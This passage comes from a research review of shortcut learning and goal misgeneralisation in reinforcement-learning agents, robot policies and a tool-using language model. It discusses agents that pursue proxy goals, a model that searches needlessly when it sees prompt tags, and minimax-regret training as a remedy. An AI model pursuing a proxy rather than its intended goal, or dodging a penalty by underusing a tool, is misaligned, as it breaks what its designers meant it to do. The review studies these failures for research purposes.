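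More importantly, $S$ can predict choices without measuring salience in the sense of the salience hypothesis. It sets the speed of learning in the simulation, but Brown and Young never compared this with how fast real agents learn from each cue. *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* describes the same problem in animal experiments. If an animal fails to learn about a sound, researchers need a separate test of its hearing before concluding that it didn't hear the sound. Otherwise, "effective stimulus" would mean whatever happened to work.

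Neuroscientists have looked for an independent measure of salience. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* notes that the neural basis of salience in the Rescorla-Wagner model remains unclear, and that researchers usually equate salience with the total neural activity a stimulus produces. A similar measurement would be much easier in an artificial network. Researchers could record how strongly a cross and a diamond affect an untrained network's layers, or time how long agents take to learn from each cue alone, and check whether the result ranks the cues in the same order as the diagonal of $SS^T$. If it did, salience would explain the agents' choices as well as predict them.

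### Where the model would still be surprised

The model adds up feature values, so the difference in value between a cross and a ring is the same in every colour. It therefore can't represent an agent that prefers crosses to rings among red objects but rings to crosses among blue ones. Of the two benchmarks fitted to each agent separately, the one with a value for every object has a loss of 0.092, and the one that adds up feature values has a loss of 0.125. Predicting the feature values from training, instead of fitting them to each agent, raises the loss further, to 0.151, which is a slightly smaller increase.

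Additive values may suit these mazes unusually well, since Brown and Young built their objects by combining colours and shapes. They expect the assumption to fail where goals are less neatly structured. In the game with keys and chests, for instance, a key is worth having only if there is a chest left to open, so keys have no fixed value.

The model also cannot predict how agents would respond to cues that were missing from the tests. No agent trained on green, but agents met green objects in the tests, and the fitting procedure used those choices to set green's entries in $S$. A purple star would have no entries. To predict how agents would respond to it, researchers would first have to observe agents choosing between purple stars and other objects. The same applies to other kinds of cue, such as a position in the level or a constant direction of movement.

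Meehl considered it unreasonable to expect a definition to identify reinforcers before any experiment. But with experience, psychologists could generalise from the physical properties of a substance and be nearly certain that a new non-toxic food containing sugar would act as a reinforcer. Nobody has found a similar rule for $S$. Such a rule would have to relate the entries of $S$ to something measurable in the picture, such as how many pixels a shape fills or which colour channels it appears in. The weak diamond and the strong cross suggest that the rule won't be simple.

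Finally, the model doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed, so they can't tell how much of the error comes from a wrong theory and how much from chance. A model of this type would give the same prediction for all 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained identically, although some preferred a red line and others a green one. If it predicted an even choice, it would be right about the group but wrong about most of the agents with a clear preference.

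All the simulated agents begin with the same latent values, but the simulation could account for luck by drawing a different set for each seed. Some of those differences would last to the end of training, because projection changes $w$ in only one direction per stage. The model would then predict a range of agents for each training history, which researchers could compare with the results of training the same agent many times.

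## Do agents outside small mazes rely on cues in the same way?

Brown and Young chose the cues in their mazes, so they knew which colours and shapes an agent could have learnt to follow. Nobody has such a list for a commercial video game or a large collection of robot recordings. Researchers there usually discover that an agent was relying on a cue when they change it and the agent fails, which may not show why the agent relied on that cue instead of another.

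### Atari agents and the opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, an agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out where to put its own paddle from the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) discovered that agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle.

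Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by overwriting values in the game's memory as it ran, because they couldn't edit its code. In their "lazy enemy" version, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, while the ball behaves as before. The opponent's paddle and the ball are now often at different heights just when the agent has to get into position, which makes this a cue-conflict test.

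The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. An agent that moves at random scores about −21.

| Training algorithm | What the agent receives | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Picture | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | Picture | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | Picture | 9 | 6 |
| PPO | Picture with the objects on separate planes | 19 | 17 |
| PPO | Positions of the objects as numbers | 19 | −20 |

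DQN learns the value of each action. IMPALA is an algorithm that shares its name with a network used in the maze experiments. The agent with separate planes still scored 17 against the lazy enemy, so an agent can play almost perfectly using only the ball as a cue.

The rules "match the height of the ball" and "match the height of the paddle" seem equally simple. The paddle covers much more of the picture than the ball, so the salience hypothesis appears to explain why the first two agents followed the paddle. But the score fell furthest for the agent that received positions as numbers, and size in the picture can't be the reason there because that agent got both heights in the same form. One guess is that the paddle is always on the screen, whereas the ball disappears between points.

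A low score is also ambiguous. The agent may have skilfully followed the opponent's motionless paddle, or it may have lost control because it had never seen the ball and that paddle so far apart. Measuring how often the agent's paddle lined up with the opponent's would distinguish the two explanations.

Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, and intended most of the variations to be easier than the original games. Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall. For 15 of the games, they also had people practise for 10 to 15 minutes, play the original game for another 15 minutes, and then play one variation.

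| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: the cars stop moving | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

The PPO agent sees the games in greyscale, so turning its boxer red changes only the boxer's shade of grey. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the agent played just as well when all the bricks turned red but hardly scored when the paddle and ball turned red. It seems to have relied on shade much more than on shape or movement to find the objects it needed.

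This resembles the reliance on colour channels in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. A single pixel is enough to show a shade, so the finding fits both the salience hypothesis and the simplicity hypothesis. Delfosse and colleagues did not measure how quickly agents learn from shape or movement alone.

The fall in Kangaroo probably has a different cause. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Agents tend to put fighting enemies ahead of reaching the joey, and the PPO agent scored more than four times as much as professional game testers. Removing the monkeys presumably removed most of its points. The game rewards punching monkeys, so it isn't a proxy here. The agents may have learnt to do it first because the monkeys come to the player, which would be an effect of density.

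The comparison with people is weaker evidence of their ability to adapt than it looks. They always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They were also beginners. Their Pong score rose from −15 on the original game to −12 on the lazy-enemy version, only slightly better than the score of the PPO agent that had lost its shortcut. The comparison does show that the changes didn't make most of the games harder for people, which is what the researchers needed to establish.

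The IMPALA agent's steady performance in Pong and Freeway suggests that reliance on a shortcut depends on how an agent learns as well as on the game. Delfosse and colleagues think the IMPALA algorithm may explain this result. However, their main text describes IMPALA as the only agent with a more complex network, while their appendix describes a similar network for PPO, so it is hard to separate the algorithm's effect from the network's.

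### Scoreboards and moving backgrounds

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a less obvious shortcut in the game Sonic the Hedgehog. Their agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving forward. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects that move backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

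Two experiments supported the maps. Agents trained on the scoreboard alone still reached the target reward of 5,000, so it was a sufficient cue in training. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The agents had therefore relied on the scoreboard to some extent, which made them worse at unfamiliar levels.

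The timer works as a cue because the training levels play out the same way each time, so an agent can learn what to do at each moment. Written as a program, this strategy would be a long list of times and actions, so a preference for short rules should have led the agent to respond to obstacles instead. The digits are sharp and never move, which might make them easy to learn from, so the case fits salience better than simplicity. But the gain from hiding the scoreboard was modest, and an agent can also make some progress by just running right.

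Song and colleagues then built a simpler version of the problem, in which the observation has two parts:

$$o = \big(f(s),\; g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Both parts contain the full state $s$ of the system. The function $f$ encodes it the same way in every level for the first part, while $g_\theta$ encodes it differently in each level $\theta$ for the second. With only one training level, a linear policy can compute its action from either part, or from any mix of the two, and do equally well. The two parts are redundant, like colour and shape in the yellow-line maze, but here adding training levels can separate them because the second part changes from level to level.

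A rough calculation shows how much it helps to train on more levels. Suppose both parts have the same overall size, and what the policy learns from one level's second part has no effect in other levels. Suppose also that the policy is linear, starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent on a squared error. Every level then strengthens the same weights on the first part, while each level's second part has its own weights. After training on $m$ levels, the first part supplies $m/(m+1)$ of the action, which is half with one level and about 91 per cent with ten. The second part supplies the rest, which is useless in a new level. The first part's share grows because of density, since the agent meets the reliable cue in every level and each unreliable cue in only one. Song and colleagues proved for a one-step control task that gradient descent can't remove the unreliable component.

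They also gave three convolutional networks only the second part, so that the networks could do well only by memorising each level. In one task, the simplest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorise two but not five, and a larger IMPALA network couldn't memorise two. But when the networks received both parts, the larger IMPALA network did best on new levels and the simplest network did worst.

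This comes close to a proper test of the salience hypothesis, because it measures how well a network can learn from the misleading cue separately from how it behaves when both cues are present. The network that learned worst from the misleading cue generalised best. But with three networks, the two rankings would line up this way by chance one time in six. The test also compares networks rather than cues, and measures how much a network can memorise rather than how fast it learns.

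*A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that control simulated bodies from images. The agent receives three consecutive frames so that it can detect movement. In a task where a cheetah-like body has to run, the saliency map of one trained critic highlighted the ground more than the body. The ground moves past as the body runs, so it also indicates speed.

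In another task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. The map highlighted the same places in all three frames, which were where the cart and pole were in the two latest ones. In the oldest frame, some of those places were background. The researchers call this imbalanced saliency. They suspect it happens because the network's first layer combines the three frames, so each filter covers the same place in all of them.

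The researchers changed the first layers to process each frame separately and overlaid moving photographs on the images during training. They then tested the agents with unfamiliar video backgrounds. The ground stayed visible in the easier test, while video replaced everything except the agent's body in the harder one.

| Running task | Ground visible | Ground replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA, an earlier method | 251 | 112 |
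| With both changes | 317 | 301 |

Each change also improved the average score across six of the harder tests when made alone. The result for separate frames supports the idea that architecture affects which parts of an image an agent can use, since the task and the training images stayed the same. It doesn't show that the ground was more salient than the body. The harder videos are also more distracting in general, so the earlier method's lower score may not be due only to the missing ground. The overlaid photographs show even less about an agent's preferences, because they weaken the link between background movement and reward during training.

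### Robots that follow the camera angle

Some shortcuts arise without any reward. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies robot policies that learn by imitation. The network receives camera images and usually a written instruction, and learns to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. The results are therefore evidence about which cues networks pick up, but not about what reinforcement learning adds.

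The researchers fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a policy already trained on large robot data sets, on demonstrations from a real robot arm filmed by two cameras. All the demonstrations of one instruction came from the first camera, and all those of another came from the second, so the camera angle predicted the right movement as well as the instruction did. To separate the two cues, the researchers gave the robot the second instruction with the view from the first camera. It tended to carry out the first instruction, so it was following the camera angle rather than the words.

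They rated how strongly the robot relied on this shortcut and measured how often it succeeded with new combinations of camera and instruction.

| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut (0 is none) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, each from its own camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object and instruction, shown from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images of each scene from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

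The third instruction helped even though each of the two original instructions still appeared with only one camera. Each camera now had two instructions, so the policy could no longer choose a movement from the angle alone and had to use the words or the objects.

The same problem can occur on a much larger scale. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of over a million recorded episodes, combines data sets that different groups collected separately. Xing and colleagues found that each data set has little variety and that images from different data sets hardly overlap. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three picked up a can of Coke instead. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different data sets, so the policies may have recognised the surroundings from the Coke data set.

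To show how this structure creates shortcuts, the researchers calculate how closely the relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction, go with the irrelevant ones $v$, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large data sets with no instructions or viewpoints in common, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

Here $C$ is the total entropy, in bits, of the instructions and viewpoints within the two data sets. If each data set has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, so each factor completely determines the other. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to one third.

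In the second case, the viewpoint still gives one bit of information by revealing which data set an image comes from, but that now leaves four possible instructions instead of one. Variety within data sets therefore makes the shortcut insufficient for identifying the instruction, and overlap between data sets makes it less informative. Only some kinds of variety help, though. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new combinations fell to zero.

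The experiments most relevant to salience varied the distance between the two groups of camera angles in a simulator. Policies relied less on the viewpoint when the groups were closer together. Xing and colleagues argue that networks first learn the features that vary most, and they support this with an analysis of linear models. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between data sets than instructions do, which would explain why policies follow the images and neglect the instructions.

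This resembles the effect of amplifying a cue in a classifier. Moving two separate groups of angles further apart doesn't make it more complicated to identify which group an angle belongs to, so simplicity alone doesn't predict the change. However, bringing the groups closer together also makes the unfamiliar combinations more like the training data, which could improve results for a different reason.

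### Prompt tags that trigger a web search

A language model is trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it already associates some cues with some actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

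In each training run, the researchers added a tag or an instruction to every question of one type. In one run, every factual question began with a made-up label naming a web index as its source. The model could then use either the content of the question or the label to decide when to search.

To separate these cues, they asked the model maths questions, which don't need a web search, with and without the label. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model searched the web for 40.1 per cent of the questions with the label and 0.9 per cent of those without. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6 and 2.7 per cent.

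The model must have learnt the connection between the label and searching in training, because the label's meaning alone doesn't explain it. A model trained on the same questions without labels searched at most 1.4 percentage points more often when the researchers added one. The connection was also easy to miss, because accuracy on the harder problems was almost the same with the label as without it. A needless search takes time, but the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly.

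In other runs, the researchers used cues associated with programming, such as a Python notebook header. They also swapped the pairings, putting programming cues with factual questions and search cues with maths. The table shows the range of increases in needless tool calls across three cues and two sets of test questions.

| Training questions with the cue | Search-related cue | Programming-related cue |
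|---|---|---|
| Factual | Search: +7.7 to +39.2 points | Search: 0 to +3.5 points |
| Maths | Python: −1.2 to +2.2 points | Python: −0.3 to +5.2 points |

Only search-related cues on factual questions had a clear effect. The 5.2-point increase is little evidence of an effect, since a model trained without cues showed a 5.3-point increase in one of the tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model has to become competent at the task that goes with the cue, and that the cue has to fit the tool in meaning. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent.

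The role of competence makes sense given the training algorithm, which has the model attempt each question eight times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the average for that question. If the attempts that use search succeed and the others fail, training makes searching more likely after similar prompts, which include the label. Training does not strengthen the link between a cue and Python if using Python makes no difference to success.

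On this account, the deciding factor is the extra reward earned by using the tool, which is slightly different from competence. The experiment compares only two tasks, so it can't separate reward from competence or rule out some other difference between searching and programming. One could test this by training the model on easier maths problems where Python clearly helped, then checking whether the programming cues began to trigger it.

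### Is semantic fit a form of salience?

The labels and headers are all visible to the model as text, so semantic fit is unlike size or contrast in a picture. But earlier training also affects a cue's salience. A model trained on many texts about web indexes and searching may need only a small adjustment to connect the two, so semantic fit can count as salience in this broad sense.

However, semantic fit depends on both the cue and the action. A notebook header may be a strong cue for using Python but a weak one for searching. Brown and Young's model and the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot represent this, because they give a cue the same salience whatever the response. Similarly, rats learn to connect a taste with sickness much more readily than with an electric shock. A model of salience for language agents would probably need a separate value for each combination of cue and action.

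The researchers also judged semantic fit themselves instead of measuring it. One of their search-related cues was an instruction to put the final answer between tags, which they included because such instructions are common in systems that retrieve documents. The instruction doesn't mention searching, yet it increased needless searches by 21.7 points on the harder maths problems, slightly more than the web index label did. Either the model linked the instruction to searching in a way most people wouldn't notice, or something else about the instruction mattered, such as its position at the end of the question.

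Researchers could measure semantic fit without relying on people's judgement by calculating, before reinforcement learning, how much each cue raises the model's probability of starting a search. Counting searches isn't sensitive enough, because the untrained model almost never searched on maths questions, with or without a cue. If these increases in probability predicted which cues later became shortcuts, semantic fit would explain the result.

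### Penalising unnecessary tool calls

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut with a tool-necessity reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without each tool call. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

After training with this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3 per cent of maths questions, even with a search-related cue. On GSM8K, it correctly answered 92.8 per cent of questions with the web index label, compared with 83.0 per cent for the model that had learnt the shortcut.

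The penalty probably works partly by teaching the model more about the cue. In training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, so penalising searches on maths questions couldn't teach the model to ignore the cue on those questions. But if the judge decided that some factual questions didn't need a search either, the model would have lost reward for searching when the cue was present.

A model could avoid the penalty by searching less often, even when it needs to search. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on maths questions, where the right number of searches is close to zero. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the model had learnt when to search or had largely stopped searching.

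### Gaps in the evidence on pretrained agents

The robot and tool-use experiments show that pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts, but they show little about which shortcuts an agent will prefer. Xing and colleagues did not identify or rank the cues that policies use in the largest robot collections. Yang and colleagues tested each tag in a separate training run, so the tags never competed. Training a model on factual questions that carry both a web index label and a notebook header, then testing each cue alone, would show whether the stronger cue stops the model from learning about the weaker one.

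Yang and colleagues also used only one seed for each run, so the order of the cues could change with another seed, as the preferences of maze agents did. The contrast between 40 per cent and 1 per cent, though, is too large to dismiss as sampling error in the test. The shortcut weakens when the cue is less closely tied to one type of question. Each run had only 30 training steps, about two passes through the 1,000 questions, and longer training or a larger model might change how close the tie has to be.

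## How much contrary evidence in training makes an agent drop a cue?

When two cues always occur together in training, only inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent follows. If the cues don't occur together in some levels, an agent that follows the proxy loses reward there, and training begins to favour the intended goal. A level is proxy-distinguishing if following the proxy earns a different reward from following the intended goal. The share of such levels needed to change an agent's behaviour roughly measures how strongly the agent prefers the proxy.

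The classifier with two weights shows how this works. Suppose one cue always matches the label, while the proxy points the wrong way in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. Let $e_a$ be the probability the classifier gives to the wrong answer when the cues agree, and $e_c$ the same probability when they conflict. Examples where the cues agree raise the proxy's weight in proportion to $(1-\alpha)e_a$, and examples where they conflict lower it in proportion to $\alpha e_c$. The weight stops growing when

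$$\frac{e_a}{e_c} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the cues conflict in 2 per cent of the examples, the proxy at first gains weight 96 per cent as fast as it would if it were never wrong, because the error starts at 0.5 on both kinds of example. Later, the classifier has little left to learn from examples where the cues agree, so the rare conflicts matter more. The proxy stops gaining weight when the error on the agreeing examples has fallen to 1/49 of the error on the conflicting ones. The reliable cue gains weight from both kinds of example, so the classifier always ends up following it if training lasts long enough. A larger proxy only delays this, so any threshold in this example depends on when training stops.

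Learning from contrary evidence is harder for an agent than for the classifier, because missing the reward doesn't show the agent what it should have done. It can learn to go to the coin only if it sometimes reaches the coin.

### Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some share of the levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. Random placement in only 2 per cent of levels, which is still 2,000 of the 100,000, made the agents much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. They tried no share between zero and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might have been enough.

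They counted an episode as goal misgeneralisation if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin still hits it sometimes, so they worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see and used that as a baseline. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than the baseline.

The coin therefore seems to have somewhat influenced even agents that usually ran past it. This makes sense if an agent learns to give the coin a little more weight whenever it comes into view near the end of a training level. That weight may be too small to make an agent turn round but large enough to make it jump for a coin just above its path.

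### Moving the cheese a little way from the corner

Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the upper-right region of the maze where the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew, agents became better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

This seems to contradict the CoinRun result. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a 5 by 5 region, it is outside the corner in 96 per cent of levels. An agent that went to the corner and stopped would nearly always fail.

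But, as with Mini and colleagues' agent, these levels still fit the rule "head for the upper right, then go to any cheese nearby". In CoinRun, the moved coins could be anywhere within reach, so no rule based on position alone would have found them all. The effect of contrary levels depends on which rules they exclude as well as how many levels there are. A few mazes with cheese at the lower left might teach an agent more than thousands with cheese two squares from the corner.

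### Smaller shares in simpler mazes

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the effect of much smaller shares of contrary evidence. They built three games in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The agent receives a stack of grids instead of a colour picture, with one grid marking the walls, another the mouse, another the cheese and so on.

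In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and an agent that reaches the dish when the cheese is elsewhere ends the episode without a reward. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, usually with 3 keys and 10 chests but sometimes with 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal from 0.001 to 10 per cent.

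With ordinary training, agents dropped the proxy only when distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, but about 1 per cent was enough in the dish game. Below those shares, they still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal.

### Weakening the link between a cue and a tool

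Yang and colleagues trained tool-using language models on factual questions, which required a search, and maths questions, which didn't. They varied how often a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, appeared with factual rather than maths questions. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of needless searches on maths questions after training.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Harder maths problems | School-level problems (GSM8K) |
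|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The model trained with 20 per cent of the cued questions contradicting the shortcut still used it, but the model trained with 30 per cent largely did not. Yang and colleagues describe this as a threshold and leave open whether it would be the same for other cues or longer training. They trained only one model at each percentage, so the sharp drop between 20 and 30 per cent may be partly due to chance. The result at 50 per cent, where the cue no longer indicated the type of question, suggests that differences of about two points mean little.

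### Why the thresholds differ

The percentages for the games are shares of all training levels, while those for the tool-use experiment are shares of the questions with the cue. The researchers also trained for different lengths of time and judged success differently. But the gap between 2 per cent of CoinRun levels and 20 to 30 per cent of cued questions is large enough to need a better explanation than these differences.

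How much contrary evidence an agent needs before it drops a cue depends partly on how salient the cue is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this directly. They had marked the dish on six identical grids and the cheese on only one, to encourage agents to rely on the dish. When they marked each on a single grid instead, ordinary training was fairly robust even when few levels distinguished the dish from the cheese. Adding more grids for the dish made agents considerably more likely to pursue it.

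In the classifier with two weights, six copies of a cue would have six weights that grow at the same speed, so together they would contribute six times as much as one copy. The extra grids increase the dish's influence in much the same way, while "go to the dish" stays just as simple and the penalty for a mistake stays the same. This is some of the best evidence that salience affects an agent's choice of cue separately from simplicity. However, the researchers did not measure how quickly an agent learns from each cue alone.

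Salience doesn't explain why agents needed more contrary evidence to drop the corner than the dish, since nothing in the grid marks the corner. The corner may be a simpler goal. But an agent that always finds cheese in the corner also gets little practice at reaching other places, whereas in the dish game the cheese and dish move around together. The corner agent has to learn new routes as well as a new target, so it may need more evidence partly because it lacks that skill, rather than because it has a stronger preference.

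The amount of reward an agent loses by making a mistake also matters, though it can't be the only factor. An agent that misses the coin in CoinRun gets no reward, but one that collects unnecessary keys in Keys and Chests may only delay its reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps before opening a chest reduces the value of that chest by about 5 per cent. Keys and Chests should therefore need more contrary levels than a game in which every mistake loses the whole reward. But the corner game, where a mistake can lose the whole reward, needed a similar share.

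Needless searches were often harmless, which probably explains much of why the language model's shortcut survived so many contradictions. But this makes it harder to explain why the shortcut disappeared at 70 per cent, since a harmless search would not push the model to stop searching. Some searches may have caused wrong answers. In the run where every cued question was factual, the model got 81.6 per cent of the GSM8K questions right with the cue and 93.4 per cent without it. That drop of 11.8 percentage points is larger than the 9.5 per cent of cued questions on which it searched, so the instruction itself must have caused some of the errors.

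Exploration could explain why so few levels were enough in CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a policy that kept moving right and jumped at random reached a randomly placed coin in 55.5 per cent of levels. An agent that has learnt only to run right will therefore often collect a moved coin by accident, and PPO can then reinforce the actions that led to it. In a maze, an agent heading for the corner is much less likely to find cheese by chance at the end of a side passage.

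The language model has a similar problem. If it searches in 2 per cent of its attempts at maths questions and makes eight attempts at each question, it will search at least once on only about 15 per cent of them. The other questions provide no search to compare with the other attempts, so the model may get little evidence about needless searches until it makes them often.

Longer training can also lower the threshold, as it did for the classifier. When 0.1 per cent of levels in the dish game were distinguishing, ordinary agents misgeneralised after 200 million steps but gradually stopped doing so with more training. At lower shares, ordinary agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most of the researchers' alternative methods did after 200 million. A threshold measured at a single training length therefore depends on that length as well as on the cue.

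### Training on the levels with the most regret

Those alternative methods use regret, which is how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible return in the same level. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal, its regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose an agent that follows the intended goal earns 1 in every level, while one that follows the proxy earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, the agents' average returns are 1 and 0.99. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and if it can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at either of these.

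Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and call a level $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training and $\beta$ their share in the new environment. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the largest shortfall allowed in training, then some policy is good enough in training but optimal for the proxy in the new environment. Its average return for the intended goal there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which the proof does not cover.

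Minimax regret training replaces the average with the worst case. It looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any mixture of levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over it. One can think of an adversary choosing the mixture after seeing the policy. In the example, the agent that follows the proxy has an average regret of only 0.01 on the training levels, but an adversary would give it nothing but distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1. The agent that follows the intended goal has a regret of 0 on any mixture.

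A policy that observes the whole level can, in principle, act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the one in the new environment. Its return there is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. Conversely, any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mixture must have worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

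This guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The adversary must find the worst mixture of levels, although a slightly imperfect adversary weakens the bound only slightly. The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels the adversary chooses. If the agent can't see everything that matters about a level, there may be mixtures in which every policy has some regret, and the guarantee can become much weaker. Most importantly, the adversary can choose only levels that the designer's simulator can produce. The designer needn't know which cue is the proxy, but the simulator must be able to produce levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal.

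### How well regret training works

In practice, an algorithm has to find high-regret levels while the agent is still learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on new levels drawn from a fixed mixture with two algorithms that keep a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one, PLR, samples levels from the same mixture, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the altered versions if their estimated regret is high.

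Both require knowing the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly with a program that solves the maze, which isn't possible in most real tasks. They also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret performed best and was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The number of grids showing the dish made little difference to these methods. A salient cue can still influence the agent at first, but the more regret this causes, the more often the algorithm selects levels where following the cue fails. The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing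 time as ordinary training.

PLR can't repeat a distinguishing level it has never sampled, and ACCEL couldn't move the cheese in the main experiments, so neither could help when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented misgeneralisation even without such levels in the mixture. But the designer has to choose which edits to allow, so a proxy nobody thought of could remain hidden if none of those edits separated it from the goal.

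In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance. If it never gets one, its best past return is no higher than its current return, and the estimated regret is close to zero even though the real regret is high. Regret training without the exact solution therefore also depends on exploration.

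The researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese to 122 different squares. Some agents that had trained on many distinguishing levels found the cheese on most squares but still failed on a few.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that chose the levels where the agent got the least reward. It mostly chose mazes where walls blocked the way to the cheese, making them unsolvable. In the corner game, such mazes took up about 80 per cent of the store for most training mixtures. The agents learnt so little that they did badly even in ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy could have done better, as in an unsolvable maze.

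### Randomising colour or texture

A designer who knows that a cue shouldn't matter can also vary the cue itself. In the yellow-line maze, giving the line a random colour in each level would break the link between colour and reward, so "go to yellow things" would fail in most levels instead of a few. Xing and colleagues did something similar when they added artificial images from the other camera's angle to their robot's training data, which greatly reduced its reliance on the viewpoint.

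Randomising the line's colour would not ensure that the agent learnt to recognise lines, because "go to any object" would still earn full reward. To rule that out, the designer would have to add objects of other shapes that give no reward. Similarly, mirroring half the CoinRun levels would stop "move right" from working, but an agent could then learn to move away from its starting point, and that behaviour is no closer to the intended goal.

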